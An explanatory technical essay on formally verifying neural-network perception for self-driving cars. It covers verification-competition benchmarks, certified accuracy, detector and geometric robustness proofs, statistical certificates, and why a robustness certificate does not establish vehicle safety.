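The rows are not directly comparable, because different teams chose the properties differently. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the transformer and residual-network benchmarks, and left out images that a basic version of its method could already verify. The share of all images that the tool could certify is therefore higher than these rows suggest. For the transformers, the team also removed images on which an attack had succeeded, so the lack of refutations there is expected. These transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Each property allowed every pixel value to change by one brightness level, and the tool had 100 seconds to decide each property.

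YOLO is a family of detectors that propose all their boxes in one pass. The competition's version keeps the output format of YOLOv2 but replaces most of the network with a much smaller one. It takes a 52 by 52 colour image, so the 1 to 308 inputs listed in the competition's summary table can't be right. It divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes in each, for a total of 845 boxes and 21,125 output numbers. The property holds if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. The other boxes are unconstrained, so a phantom car elsewhere in the image would not violate the property. The proof also covers only the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression. α,β-CROWN proved most of these properties in about two seconds.

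No tool proved any of the 45 properties for the three traffic-sign classifiers, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, although the most accurate classifier recognized 96% of German test signs. The properties allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels. The classifiers are binarized networks, which save memory and energy by rounding their weights to −1 or 1 and replacing the ReLU with a function that outputs only the sign of its input. This function helps explain both the counterexamples and the lack of proofs. An arbitrarily small change can flip a neuron from −1 to 1 if its sum is near zero, and a verifier that bounds this jump with straight lines gets loose bounds.

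The Collins Aerospace network has as many inputs as a 640 by 640 pixel colour image, close to what a car's detector takes. All six of its properties were false, and four tools refuted all of them. A refutation requires only one bad input, which an attack can often find by running the network and following its gradients. These six results therefore show that the network is fragile, but not whether a verifier could prove a true property at that image size.

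### Why a larger network can be easier to verify

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, has 138 million parameters. About 103 million of them are in one layer, which turns 25,088 values into 4,096 and has a separate weight for every input-output pair. That layer has only 4,096 ReLUs, and linear bounds pass through fixed weights without any loss. The convolutional layers reuse the same small filters across the whole image, so they need few parameters, but they contain nearly all of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs. Most of the parameters therefore increase the verifier's memory use and arithmetic, but most of the splitting happens at the ReLUs in the convolutional layers.

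The number of undecided ReLUs depends on the permitted change to the input. The VGG-16 properties permit changes to as little as one pixel or as much as all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel may change, the change reaches at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the first layer's 3.2 million neurons, because that layer applies 64 filters that each cover 3 by 3 pixels. The layer's other neurons keep fixed values, so they can't be undecided. The affected area grows with each layer, but if the change is small, few neurons in that area cross zero.

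Ladner and colleagues do not state how far each value may move, so the 18 proofs can't be translated into a claim about photographs. The running times suggest that most of the properties were easy to prove. α,β-CROWN proved fifteen of them in 9 to 26 seconds, and most of those took almost exactly the same time, a little over 9 seconds. We would expect such similar times if one calculation of the bounds settled each question without branching. The remaining three took about 18 minutes each.

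In other benchmarks, parameter count is an even poorer guide to difficulty. The networks in one benchmark have up to 68 million parameters. Each takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, generates a camera image of a vehicle at that distance, and estimates the distance from the image. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 properties. Because these networks have only five inputs, a verifier can divide the input ranges into small pieces instead of splitting on millions of neurons. The networks in another benchmark have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its properties.

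ReluSplitter, a benchmark from George Mason University, directly tests the effect of undecided neurons. It rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems, which included both the original and rewritten networks, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled only 94.

### The price of certified accuracy

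Individual proofs don't show how often a network is both right and provably robust. Certified accuracy does. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six classifiers with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training that combines training on attacked images with training on interval bounds. α,β-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The results, as Ladner and colleagues report them, were:

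| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

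CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the best ordinary classifiers get more than 99% of its test images right. The standard network is easier to verify but about 16 percentage points less accurate. On a further 17% of the test images, its answer is correct but lacks a proof of robustness even to a change of two brightness levels. At eight levels, certified accuracy falls to about 35%. TinyImageNet is harder, with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, and certified accuracy there is about 28% for a change of a single level. In these results, certified accuracy falls quickly as images become larger and classes more numerous, but the percentages don't carry over to a detector that only has to find vehicles, because both datasets are general-purpose.

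Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those alone took about 35 days of computing. The timeouts may also explain why, in the table, widening the CIFAR-10 network at the smaller radius raised its accuracy but cut its certified accuracy by almost six points. If every property that timed out were true, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one, so the wide network may be more robust even though the verifier couldn't confirm it in time.

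Although computing time usually rises with the radius, the larger radius produced fewer timeouts, probably because of how the networks were trained. To meet the requirement at 8/255, the networks had to become much simpler functions with tighter bounds, which made them easier to verify but lowered their accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

### From classifiers to detectors

A classifier's proof compares a handful of scores. For a detector, the position of the box matters too, and the usual measure of position is its overlap with the true box. Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, a ratio that tools built for linear conditions can't bound directly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, developed a method for this called IBP IoU and tried it on a network that finds the runway as an aircraft comes in to land. (IoU stands for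 "intersection over union", the technical name for overlap.)

An ordinary verifier first computes a range for each of the box's four coordinates over all permitted changes to the image. The method then finds the lowest overlap that any box within those ranges can have with the true one. Plain interval arithmetic can underestimate this minimum because it combines values that no single box can have. Suppose the true box is a square of side 10, and the predicted box matches it except for its right edge, which may lie anywhere from 6 to 10. The shared area is between 60 and 100, and so is the area of the predicted box. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest shared area with the largest predicted box and gets 60 / (100 + 100 − 60), or about 0.43. The actual minimum is 60 / 100 = 0.6, which occurs when the edge is at 6 and both areas are 60.

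Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the fact that overlap never falls when one coordinate moves closer to its true value while the other three stay fixed. The lowest overlap must therefore occur at a box with every coordinate at one end of its range. There are only sixteen such boxes, so the exact minimum takes almost no time to compute. In the example, the exact method proves that overlap stays above 0.5, which plain intervals cannot do.

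The experiment used 40 synthetic images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, each reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The network has three convolutional layers and outputs the four corner coordinates of a single box. For independent noise on every pixel value, the share of boxes with a certified overlap of at least 0.5 fell from 97.2% at a noise level of 0.0004 to 75.0% at 0.0006 and 27.8% at 0.0008. With plain interval arithmetic in the second step, the shares were 25.0%, 2.8% and zero.

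These noise levels are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one brightness level in an image stored with 256 levels. The certified set therefore contains no other image that could be stored that way. The method did much better with changes that have only one degree of freedom, compared with 196,608 for the noise. When the whole image became brighter or darker by a single amount, it certified 66.7% of boxes at 0.008, about two brightness levels.

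Cohen and colleagues also found that the network was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. Instability at a distance would matter just as much to the car approaching the van. They call their network a toy model and leave non-maximum suppression and standard YOLO detectors to future work.

A detector that engineers would deploy has proved much harder to certify. Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, studied one that finds harbour walls in sonar images from an underwater vehicle. It derives from YOLOX-Nano, the smallest standard YOLOX model, with about a million parameters. They defined two formal robustness properties, one for noise across the whole image and one for the dark lines that appear when the sonar leaves the water in rough weather. They judged a full proof infeasible for most networks of realistic size, so they ran only the attack that α,β-CROWN uses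 before it attempts a proof. If the attack found no counterexample within two minutes, they counted the property as satisfied. The test is useful, and they retrained the detector on the counterexamples it found, but they state that it gives no formal guarantee.

Autoware's camera detector also belongs to the YOLOX family. Its input is usually a 960 by 960 pixel image. It predicts one box per cell on three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide.

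| Detector | Image | Input values | Candidate boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway network | 256 × 256 pixels | 196,608 | 1 |
| Competition's cut-down YOLO | 52 × 52 pixels | 8,112 | 845 |
| Autoware's camera detector | 960 × 960 pixels | 2,764,800 | 18,900 |

The small version of YOLOX has about 9 million parameters, a fifteenth as many as VGG-16. Years ago, verifiers could already handle networks with more parameters than a driving detector. But Autoware's detector takes about 340 times as many input values as the largest detector in the competition that has a substantial record of proofs. A van 60 metres away might cover a few dozen pixels in the full image, and would be almost invisible if engineers shrank the image to 52 pixels across so that the verifier could handle it. Some driving networks take even more input values, because they combine images from six or more cameras before producing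 any boxes.

### How far to trust a verifier that answers "holds"

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A "holds" answer is harder to check because most tools don't produce a proof that another program could check. Anyone relying on the answer therefore has to trust the tool, which can be wrong because of rounding errors or bugs.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated the rounding problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They adjusted test images until a complete verifier could only just prove them robust. With so little margin, rounding errors in the verifier and the network were enough to change the outcome, and Jia and Rinard found images inside the supposedly safe sets that the real network misclassified. Unlike Szász and colleagues, they did not sabotage the networks.

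A verifier can account for floating-point rounding errors by rounding every bound outwards, so that the range always contains the true value, but this makes it slower. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic only when the tool runs on a CPU. Kaulen and colleagues list it on a machine without a GPU in 2025, but its team chose a machine with one in 2026.

Rounding also makes the competition hard to judge. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it with an input just outside the permitted set. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required inputs to respect the limits exactly. They accepted an output discrepancy of up to 0.0001, but did not count such a borderline counterexample against a tool that had returned "holds". They acknowledge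 that their reference calculation is itself rounded, so the fixed software version makes the verdicts reproducible but not exact.

Ordinary bugs seem to cause more trouble. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties, nnenum received 58 and α,β-CROWN received one. The organizers count wrong answers and missing or invalid counterexamples together, so not every penalty is a false proof. Agate received 955, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

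A tool with few penalties may still be unsound, however. SobolBox runs a network on many inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs, without analysing the network's weights. It answers "holds" if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. Its developer says these answers are unsound, but SobolBox still received full points for 204 of them and only two penalties in the main track. Under the competition's rules, a "holds" answer counts as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a tool can earn points without proving the property.

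The SoundnessBench benchmark makes such luck less likely. Some of its networks were trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss, so a verifier that wrongly answers "holds" for one of them contradicts a known counterexample. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the benchmark's 60 properties, refuted 45 and received its only penalty on the remaining one. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. The α,β-CROWN team also designed this benchmark, which may have helped its tool find the hidden counterexamples.

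The vision transformers had no such safeguard. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 of their properties held, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds for each property, including those that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 100 seconds. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, but its results on other benchmarks give reason for doubt. It proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 networks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and settled none for TinyImageNet. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, eight of the 72 properties were false. ACT refuted one and received penalties on the other seven.

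All 200 transformer properties may well be true, since a strong attack failed on every image, but that would not make ACT's proofs valid. The benchmark's developers warn that removing the images with known counterexamples left it poorly suited to exposing unsound verifiers. Until someone checks ACT's method or adds false properties to the set, 123 is the safer figure.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It came second with 3,108 properties settled, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which was built over years of research. It received no penalties, even on SoundnessBench, where it refuted 39 properties. This is encouraging evidence that its results can be trusted, but it covers only the properties for which somebody had a counterexample.

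A better remedy would be for verifiers to output a proof that a small, independent program can check. It would then hardly matter whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

### Do statistical certificates scale further?

Statistical certificates scale to larger networks because they only run the network and don't analyse its weights. The compute they need therefore grows no faster than the compute needed to run the network. However, they either certify a modified version of the network or leave out a small share of inputs.

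Randomized smoothing does the former, since its certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of an image and not to the original network. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and $p$ a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance $r$, that probability can fall no lower than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

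where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner keeps its majority as long as this value stays above one half, so the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.977$, the radius is 0.5. The distance here is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter applied randomized smoothing to full-size ImageNet photographs in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their smoothed ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. By 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. No deterministic verifier comes close to these results on images of that size.

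The radius measures total distance across all values, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by 0.5 / 388, or about a third of a brightness level. To cover every change of up to two levels per value, the radius must be about 3. At that radius, the 2019 method certified 12% of images. Its certificates allow much larger changes per value when only a few pixels change, because the total distance is spread over fewer values.

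The certificate's reliability also depends on the sample used to compute it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimated $p$ from 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per photograph on a graphics card of the time, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 2.2 km. A car could skip computing the certificate and make its decisions by a vote over fewer copies. Even with 100 copies per frame, a camera taking 10 frames a second would require 1,000 runs of the network every second, and a vote that small sometimes produces no clear winner. If the car dropped the vote entirely, the certificate would not apply to the network it was using.

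A detector outputs coordinates, which can't be chosen by vote. *Detection as Regression* (Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median of each coordinate. The same mathematics gives a bound on how far an attacker can move that median. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, the median must stay between the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles of the results from noisy copies of the original image. If those percentiles put the bottom edge of the van's box at pixel rows 412 and 431, no change to the image within the radius can move the median edge outside those rows, apart from the sampling error.

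Missed detections weaken this guarantee. If the detector misses the van in a noisy copy, there is no edge to record, so the method has to treat the edge as infinitely far away. Once more than 2.3% of copies miss the van, one of the two bounds becomes infinite and the certificate no longer limits the box's position. Noise is most likely to hide distant objects, so the method is weakest where early detection would be most valuable. Like voting, it also requires the car to run its detector many times on each frame.

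Conformal methods leave the network unchanged. They draw random images from the permitted set, measure how far the outputs move, and use the results to predict a range for the outputs on further random images. Ladner and colleagues list two tools that offer conformal methods, NNV and n2v. NNV's developers use them for networks too large for their exact methods, and have also applied them to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. For a street image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and 19 classes, such a network outputs about 40 million scores, far more than any detector in the competition.

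In the simplest version, an engineer draws 10,000 random images and records the largest change in any score for each one. The largest of these values becomes the limit. If fewer than 99.9% of all such images stayed within that limit, the chance of the sample turning out this way would be at most $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.00005. The engineer can therefore be 99.995% confident that at least 99.9% of random images from the set stay within it. This takes 10,000 runs of the network however many pixels it labels, all before deployment, so the car does no extra computation.

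But the images left out may be the dangerous ones. If a score adds up $n$ pixel values with equal weight, and each value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, an attacker can move the score by $n\varepsilon$ by pushing every value in the same direction. Independent random changes mostly cancel out, so they typically move the score by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. For the 8,112 values of the competition's YOLO images, the attacker's change is 156 times as large as the typical random change. Even the largest change among 10,000 random samples would be only about a fortieth of the attacker's.

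The conformal guarantee suits electronic noise in a camera sensor, which is close to random, and it can cover networks too large for any deterministic verifier. But a shadow, a dirty lens or a deliberate attack changes many pixels together, and random sampling of individual pixels will almost never produce an image like that.

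## Can "detects every pedestrian" be stated as a property to prove?

Nobody has found a formula over pixels that picks out the images containing a pedestrian, so a verifier can't prove "detects every pedestrian" as a property. A detector like Autoware's takes 2.8 million numbers as input, and the formula would have to be true of those numbers exactly when the scene includes a person. Researchers instead prove that a network's output remains stable when chosen images are changed within set limits, and they have spent years trying to make those changes resemble the ones that occur in camera images on the road.

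### Why there is no formula

The formula is easy to write if the world is simple enough. *CAMUS* (2019), a framework for building specifications from simulators, includes a toy problem with small black-and-white images in which every white pixel is an obstacle. The network must answer "change direction" if the lower half of the image contains at least one white pixel. Because obstacles in this world are white pixels by definition, the specification fixes the correct answer for every possible image without any labels.

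Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. An engineer could try "something with a head, a torso, arms and legs", an example that *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) discusses. But this replaces one undefined concept with four more, which the paper calls the grounding problem. The definition also fails when a parked car hides the person's legs. Roads present the same difficulty. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) calls it "practically impossible" to write "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on an image.

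Engineers use neural networks for perception partly because they can't write down a rule for recognising pedestrians. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts it as an advantage of learning that training data can stand in for an explicit specification. The paper separates the behaviour engineers intend from what they specify and what they get. A proof compares only the specified and actual behaviour. If the specification is "the answer stays the same within two brightness levels", a network can meet it and still miss pedestrians.

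### What a proof around one image leaves out

Local robustness needs no definition of a pedestrian because it only requires the network's answer on a given image to stay the same on every neighbouring image. If the detector misses a person in the original image, a successful proof shows that it also misses them in all the neighbouring ones. Certified accuracy exposes this error by checking the network's answer against a label, but it covers only labelled images and their neighbours. It does not cover scenes that nobody photographed, such as a particular person pushing a bicycle through sleet.

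Even the next frame from the same camera usually falls outside the set. Suppose a dark coat at brightness level 40 is in front of a pale wall at level 200. If the picture shifts by a fraction of a pixel, the pixels along the coat's edge blend the two levels, and a shift of one eightieth of a pixel changes them by 160 / 80 = 2 levels. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shifts the picture that much when it turns 0.0007 degrees. A turn of one degree moves the picture by about 17 pixels and changes some values by 160 levels, though a human driver would see the same scene.

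A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, compare two altered versions of a handwritten digit. The brightened one lies at a distance of 17.16 from the original and the one with random noise at 16.02. Any radius that includes the brightened digit therefore includes the noisy one too, although it is less clear what the right answer for that image should be. They proposed replacing the distance with a transformation $T_\kappa$ whose parameters $\kappa$ say how far to shift, enlarge or brighten the image:

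$$\text{for every } \kappa \text{ in the permitted range:}\quad N(T_\kappa(x)) = N(x).$$

Changes in brightness and contrast are simple to include, since they multiply every pixel value by one number and add another. Kouvaros and Lomuscio added each transformation as an extra layer in front of the network and passed the combined network to a mixed-integer solver. Their network had 1,481 nodes and classified 93% of digits correctly. They tested 100 correctly classified digits and could prove the network robust on at most seven of them in any setting. The method may have been too strict, because it also lets each pixel vary independently to allow for shifts of less than a pixel, which brings back some of the noise they wanted to exclude.

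### From turning the picture to moving the camera

Rotating a picture is harder to express than brightening it, because each pixel takes its new value from somewhere else. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) treats the angle as the unknown. As the picture rotates, the value of each pixel traces a curve. The paper's tool, Super-DeepG, calculates a few points on the curve and fits one straight line below them and another above. The curve might still cross a line between those points, so the tool measures the gap between curve and line at closely spaced angles and calculates a limit on how fast that gap can change. If the limit is 50 levels per degree and the measurements are 0.1 degrees apart, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a measurement, so moving the line outwards by 2.5 levels is enough. The verifier then receives pixel values that all depend on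 the same angle, with the narrow band between the lines as the only remaining uncertainty.

Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 images for every rotation of up to 10 degrees in either direction. That is close to the maximum of 74, the number the network classified correctly without rotation. Super-DeepG took about 8 seconds per image on a graphics card, compared with 40 minutes for the older CPU-based method it builds on. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. These results are all for classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues, who also certified the single-box runway detector, name object detection as their next step.

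These transformations move a flat picture around, whereas a car moves its camera through a scene. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, call robustness to camera motion an open problem and solve part of it, for flat surfaces such as traffic signs, road markings and runways. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix that takes each point in one picture to the matching point in the other:

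$$H = K\left(R-\frac{t\,n^{\top}}{d}\right)K^{-1}.$$

Here $K$ describes the camera, $R$ and $t$ are its rotation and movement, and $n$ and $d$ are the direction and distance of the surface. Durand and colleagues use this formula to derive each pixel's curve and enclose it between straight lines, much as Super-DeepG does.

They allowed rotations of up to 5 degrees and tested 100 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, they certified 69 images when the camera rolled about its viewing axis, which only turns the picture, but 10 when it tilted up and 7 when it turned sideways. For traffic-sign networks from the verification competition, they certified no images under any of six kinds of movement, although 178 of the checks timed out. They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, which had no special training for robustness. They certified it on 16% of images for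 shifts of 10 cm and on 1% for rotations of one degree. A missing certificate leaves a developer without proof that the network is robust on that image, but it doesn't prove that the network fails, since the band between the lines also contains images that no camera movement would produce.

If the camera only rotates, $t$ is zero and the formula doesn't depend on the surface, so the result holds for any scene. If the camera changes position, depth matters. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 m away in front of a wall 30 m away, and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 cm sideways. The pedestrian shifts by 1,000 × 0.1 / 10 = 10 pixels and the wall by about 3. This reveals a strip of wall about 7 pixels wide that the original photograph doesn't show. A proof for scenes with depth therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the scene.

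The MetaRoom benchmark, which Hanjiang Hu of Carnegie Mellon University and others contributed to the verification competition, has such models. Its networks sort indoor objects into 20 classes from 32-by-56-pixel colour images. A dense cloud of measured points for each room lets a program calculate the view from any camera position. For each property, the developers moved or rotated the camera slightly and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2026 proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six.

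The movements, however, are as small as 0.00001 m or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Each range of positions spans 0.00002 m, so covering one metre would take 1 / 0.00002 = 50,000 ranges. At one second per proof, that is about 14 hours for one line of travel through one motionless room. Allowing sideways movement too would take 2.5 billion ranges for a square metre. The car that approached the broken-down van at 20 m/s would cross one of these ranges in a millionth of a second.

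Part of the difficulty is that the benchmark gives the verifier a separate range for each pixel and ignores that all the pixels depend on one camera position. These ranges allow images that no camera position could produce, and a counterexample may be one of them. Durand and colleagues kept that dependence and could certify some images over 10 cm, but only by assuming that the scene was flat.

### Can a second network supply the definition?

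Cheng and colleagues instead trained a network to recognize the condition they couldn't write down. They studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to. A second, smaller network, which they call a characterizer, uses the values of neurons near the first network's output to detect whether the road bends to the right. The verifier then searches for neuron values at which the characterizer detects a right bend and the first network steers left. The proof covers only the last few layers, so the size of the rest hardly matters. To avoid false alarms from neuron values that never occur, they restricted the search to the region that training images had reached. This restriction requires a monitor in the car that warns whenever the values leave that region.

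Using data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on. The second network did little better than chance at characterizing traffic in adjacent lanes. They suspect that the layers near the output had already discarded that information.

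The proofs also assume that the characterizer is right about every possible image. For cases where it isn't, Cheng and colleagues give a weaker, statistical guarantee that omits the share $\gamma$ of images that have the property but that the characterizer misses. Suppose one frame in ten shows a pedestrian and the characterizer misses one in fifty of those. Then $\gamma$ is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and at ten frames a second the car meets an uncovered pedestrian frame every 50 seconds on average. These may well be the frames that matter most, because both networks read the same neurons. If the early layers blend a person into the background, neither network is likely to detect them.

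*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) replaces the specially trained characterizer with CLIP, a general-purpose model that learned from captioned images to represent pictures and text as vectors in the same space. A developer can write a rule such as "if the network outputs 'truck', the image must match 'wheels' more strongly than 'ears'". The method fits a simple map from the network's internal vectors to CLIP's and checks the rule in CLIP's vector space, which avoids reasoning about pixels. A program could then check a definition of a pedestrian in terms of heads, torsos and legs. But the grounding problem would remain, because "leg" would mean whatever CLIP had learned to associate with the word, and the only way to validate that is to try it on images.

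### Why an error in the scene model undoes the proof

It is much easier to say where a pedestrian is in the world than in an image. Let $s$ be the true state of the scene, including everyone's position, and $e$ the conditions, such as light and weather. The requirement is then

$$\text{for every } s \text{ and } e \text{ in the operational design domain:}\quad \text{person}(s) \Rightarrow \text{detected}\big(N(p(s,e))\big),$$

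where $\text{person}(s)$ might mean that somebody stands in plain view within 60 m of the car. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, make the same point about lanes, which are hard to define by pixel brightness even though "stay in the lane" is a clear requirement. Perception contracts exploit this by comparing the estimated state with the true one.

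The difficulty now lies in $p$, the process in the formula that turns a scene into an image. Hsieh and colleagues point out that engineers may not know every condition that affects the image, let alone exactly how each one does. They conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the real sensor. A proof has to use a model of the sensor instead, such as a homography, a point cloud, a rendered scene like those in *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), or a learned image generator like the one in *Generate and Verify* (2020).

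The result carries over to the road only if the model's set of images for each scene includes the image the real camera would record. Suppose a proof covers every camera position between 60 m and 50 m from a pedestrian, but the model assumes a clean lens. If a raindrop blurs the pedestrian in the image, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion doesn't apply to that image. More computing can't fix this, and the verifier can't detect it, because the verifier works only with the model. Similarly, a taxiway model that left out the aircraft's own shadow would have excluded the images that caused the early TaxiNet failures.

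Engineers could add a safety margin by letting the model produce a wider range of images. But it is harder to prove anything about a wider set, and the set will include more images that no camera would take, on which the network may fail harmlessly. A more faithful model avoids that, but then someone has to show that it is faithful, and measurements can establish this only for the conditions in which they were taken.

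### The case for local robustness

Local robustness avoids these problems with models. Its definition is short and needs no theory of cameras or weather, and its counterexamples are easy to check. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends such certificates, mainly as protection against deliberate attacks. Here $\ell_p$ stands for a family of distances that includes the largest change to any pixel. Defences without a proof tend to last only until somebody finds a better attack, whereas a certificate rules out every attack within its radius. The paper also argues that accuracy and certifiable robustness don't conflict in principle, since under mild assumptions about the data some function achieves both perfectly. This doesn't help a developer find that function, and the certified accuracies from the 2026 competition suggest that current training is a long way from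 it.

According to Kouvaros and Lomuscio, a proof can form part of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and counterexamples can help improve the network. They tested a network that read only 19% of transformed digits correctly. They used their tool to generate more than 10,000 such digits and added them to the training set. Retraining raised the network's accuracy on transformed digits modestly, to 26%.

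Checking local robustness is better for refuting "detects every pedestrian" than for supporting it. If changing an image by two brightness levels makes the detector miss a person who is still plainly visible, that one counterexample disproves the claim, and no formal definition of a pedestrian is needed to recognize it. But a thousand successful proofs cover only images very close to the thousand photographs tested.

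## Why does a robustness certificate not show that the vehicle is safe?

A robustness certificate proves a limit on how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Whether a car stops in time depends on how far the output is from the truth, how long an error lasts and how the rest of the car responds to it. Robustness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the car to stop safely.

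Researchers study robustness more than any other property because it is generic, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). The same formula applies to a network that reads traffic signs and one that detects malware, which is possible only because the formula contains nothing about roads, brakes or vans.

### What each claim covers

Suppose a network $N$ estimates the distance to the van, and a developer has proved it robust on $m$ photographs. The certificate is

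$$\text{for every } x\in\{x_1,\dots,x_m\} \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon:\quad |N(x')-N(x)|\le\delta.$$

The safety claim is

$$\text{for every } s_0\in S_0,\ \text{every sequence } e_0,e_1,\dots \text{ in } E \text{ and every } k\ge0:\quad s_k\in C,$$

$$\text{where}\quad s_{k+1}=f\big(s_k,\,h(N(p(s_k,e_k)))\big).$$

Here $S_0$ is the set of permitted starting states, $E$ is the set of light, weather and other conditions in the operational design domain, and $C$ is the set of safe states, such as those in which the car has not touched the van. As before, $p$ is the camera and $f$ is the dynamics, but $h$ now stands for everything that turns estimates into braking and steering.

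*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) defines "robust safety" in the same way, as safety from every initial state, under every sequence of disturbances and for all time. Here "robust" describes a whole system that stays safe despite disturbances. Testing can't establish robust safety because, as *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) points out, a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next.

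### A stable network in a car that crashes

The car approaches the van at 20 m/s and needs 50 m to stop. Its designers add a margin of 5 m, so it starts to brake when the estimated distance falls to 55 m. But the network overestimates every distance by 20%, perhaps because the camera has a wider lens than the one used in training, which makes everything look smaller. Suppose the network has the best possible certificate, with $\delta=0$, so no permitted change to any of the photographs alters its output.

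When the estimate reaches 55 m, the true distance is 55 / 1.2 = 45.8 m. The car covers 10 m before the brakes act, which leaves 35.8 m. It hits the van at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times5\times35.8}\approx6.5\text{ m/s},$$

or about 23 km/h.

A second car uses the same network but brakes when the estimated distance is 70 m. It starts to brake at a true distance of 70 / 1.2 = 58.3 m and stops 8 m short of the van. The certificate holds for both cars, so it does not show which one is safe.

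*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the same point about engineering in general, that a component can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. Its example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software's engineers had been told to expect signals from the legs at touchdown, so the software treated these as a sign that the spacecraft had landed and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both worked as designed.

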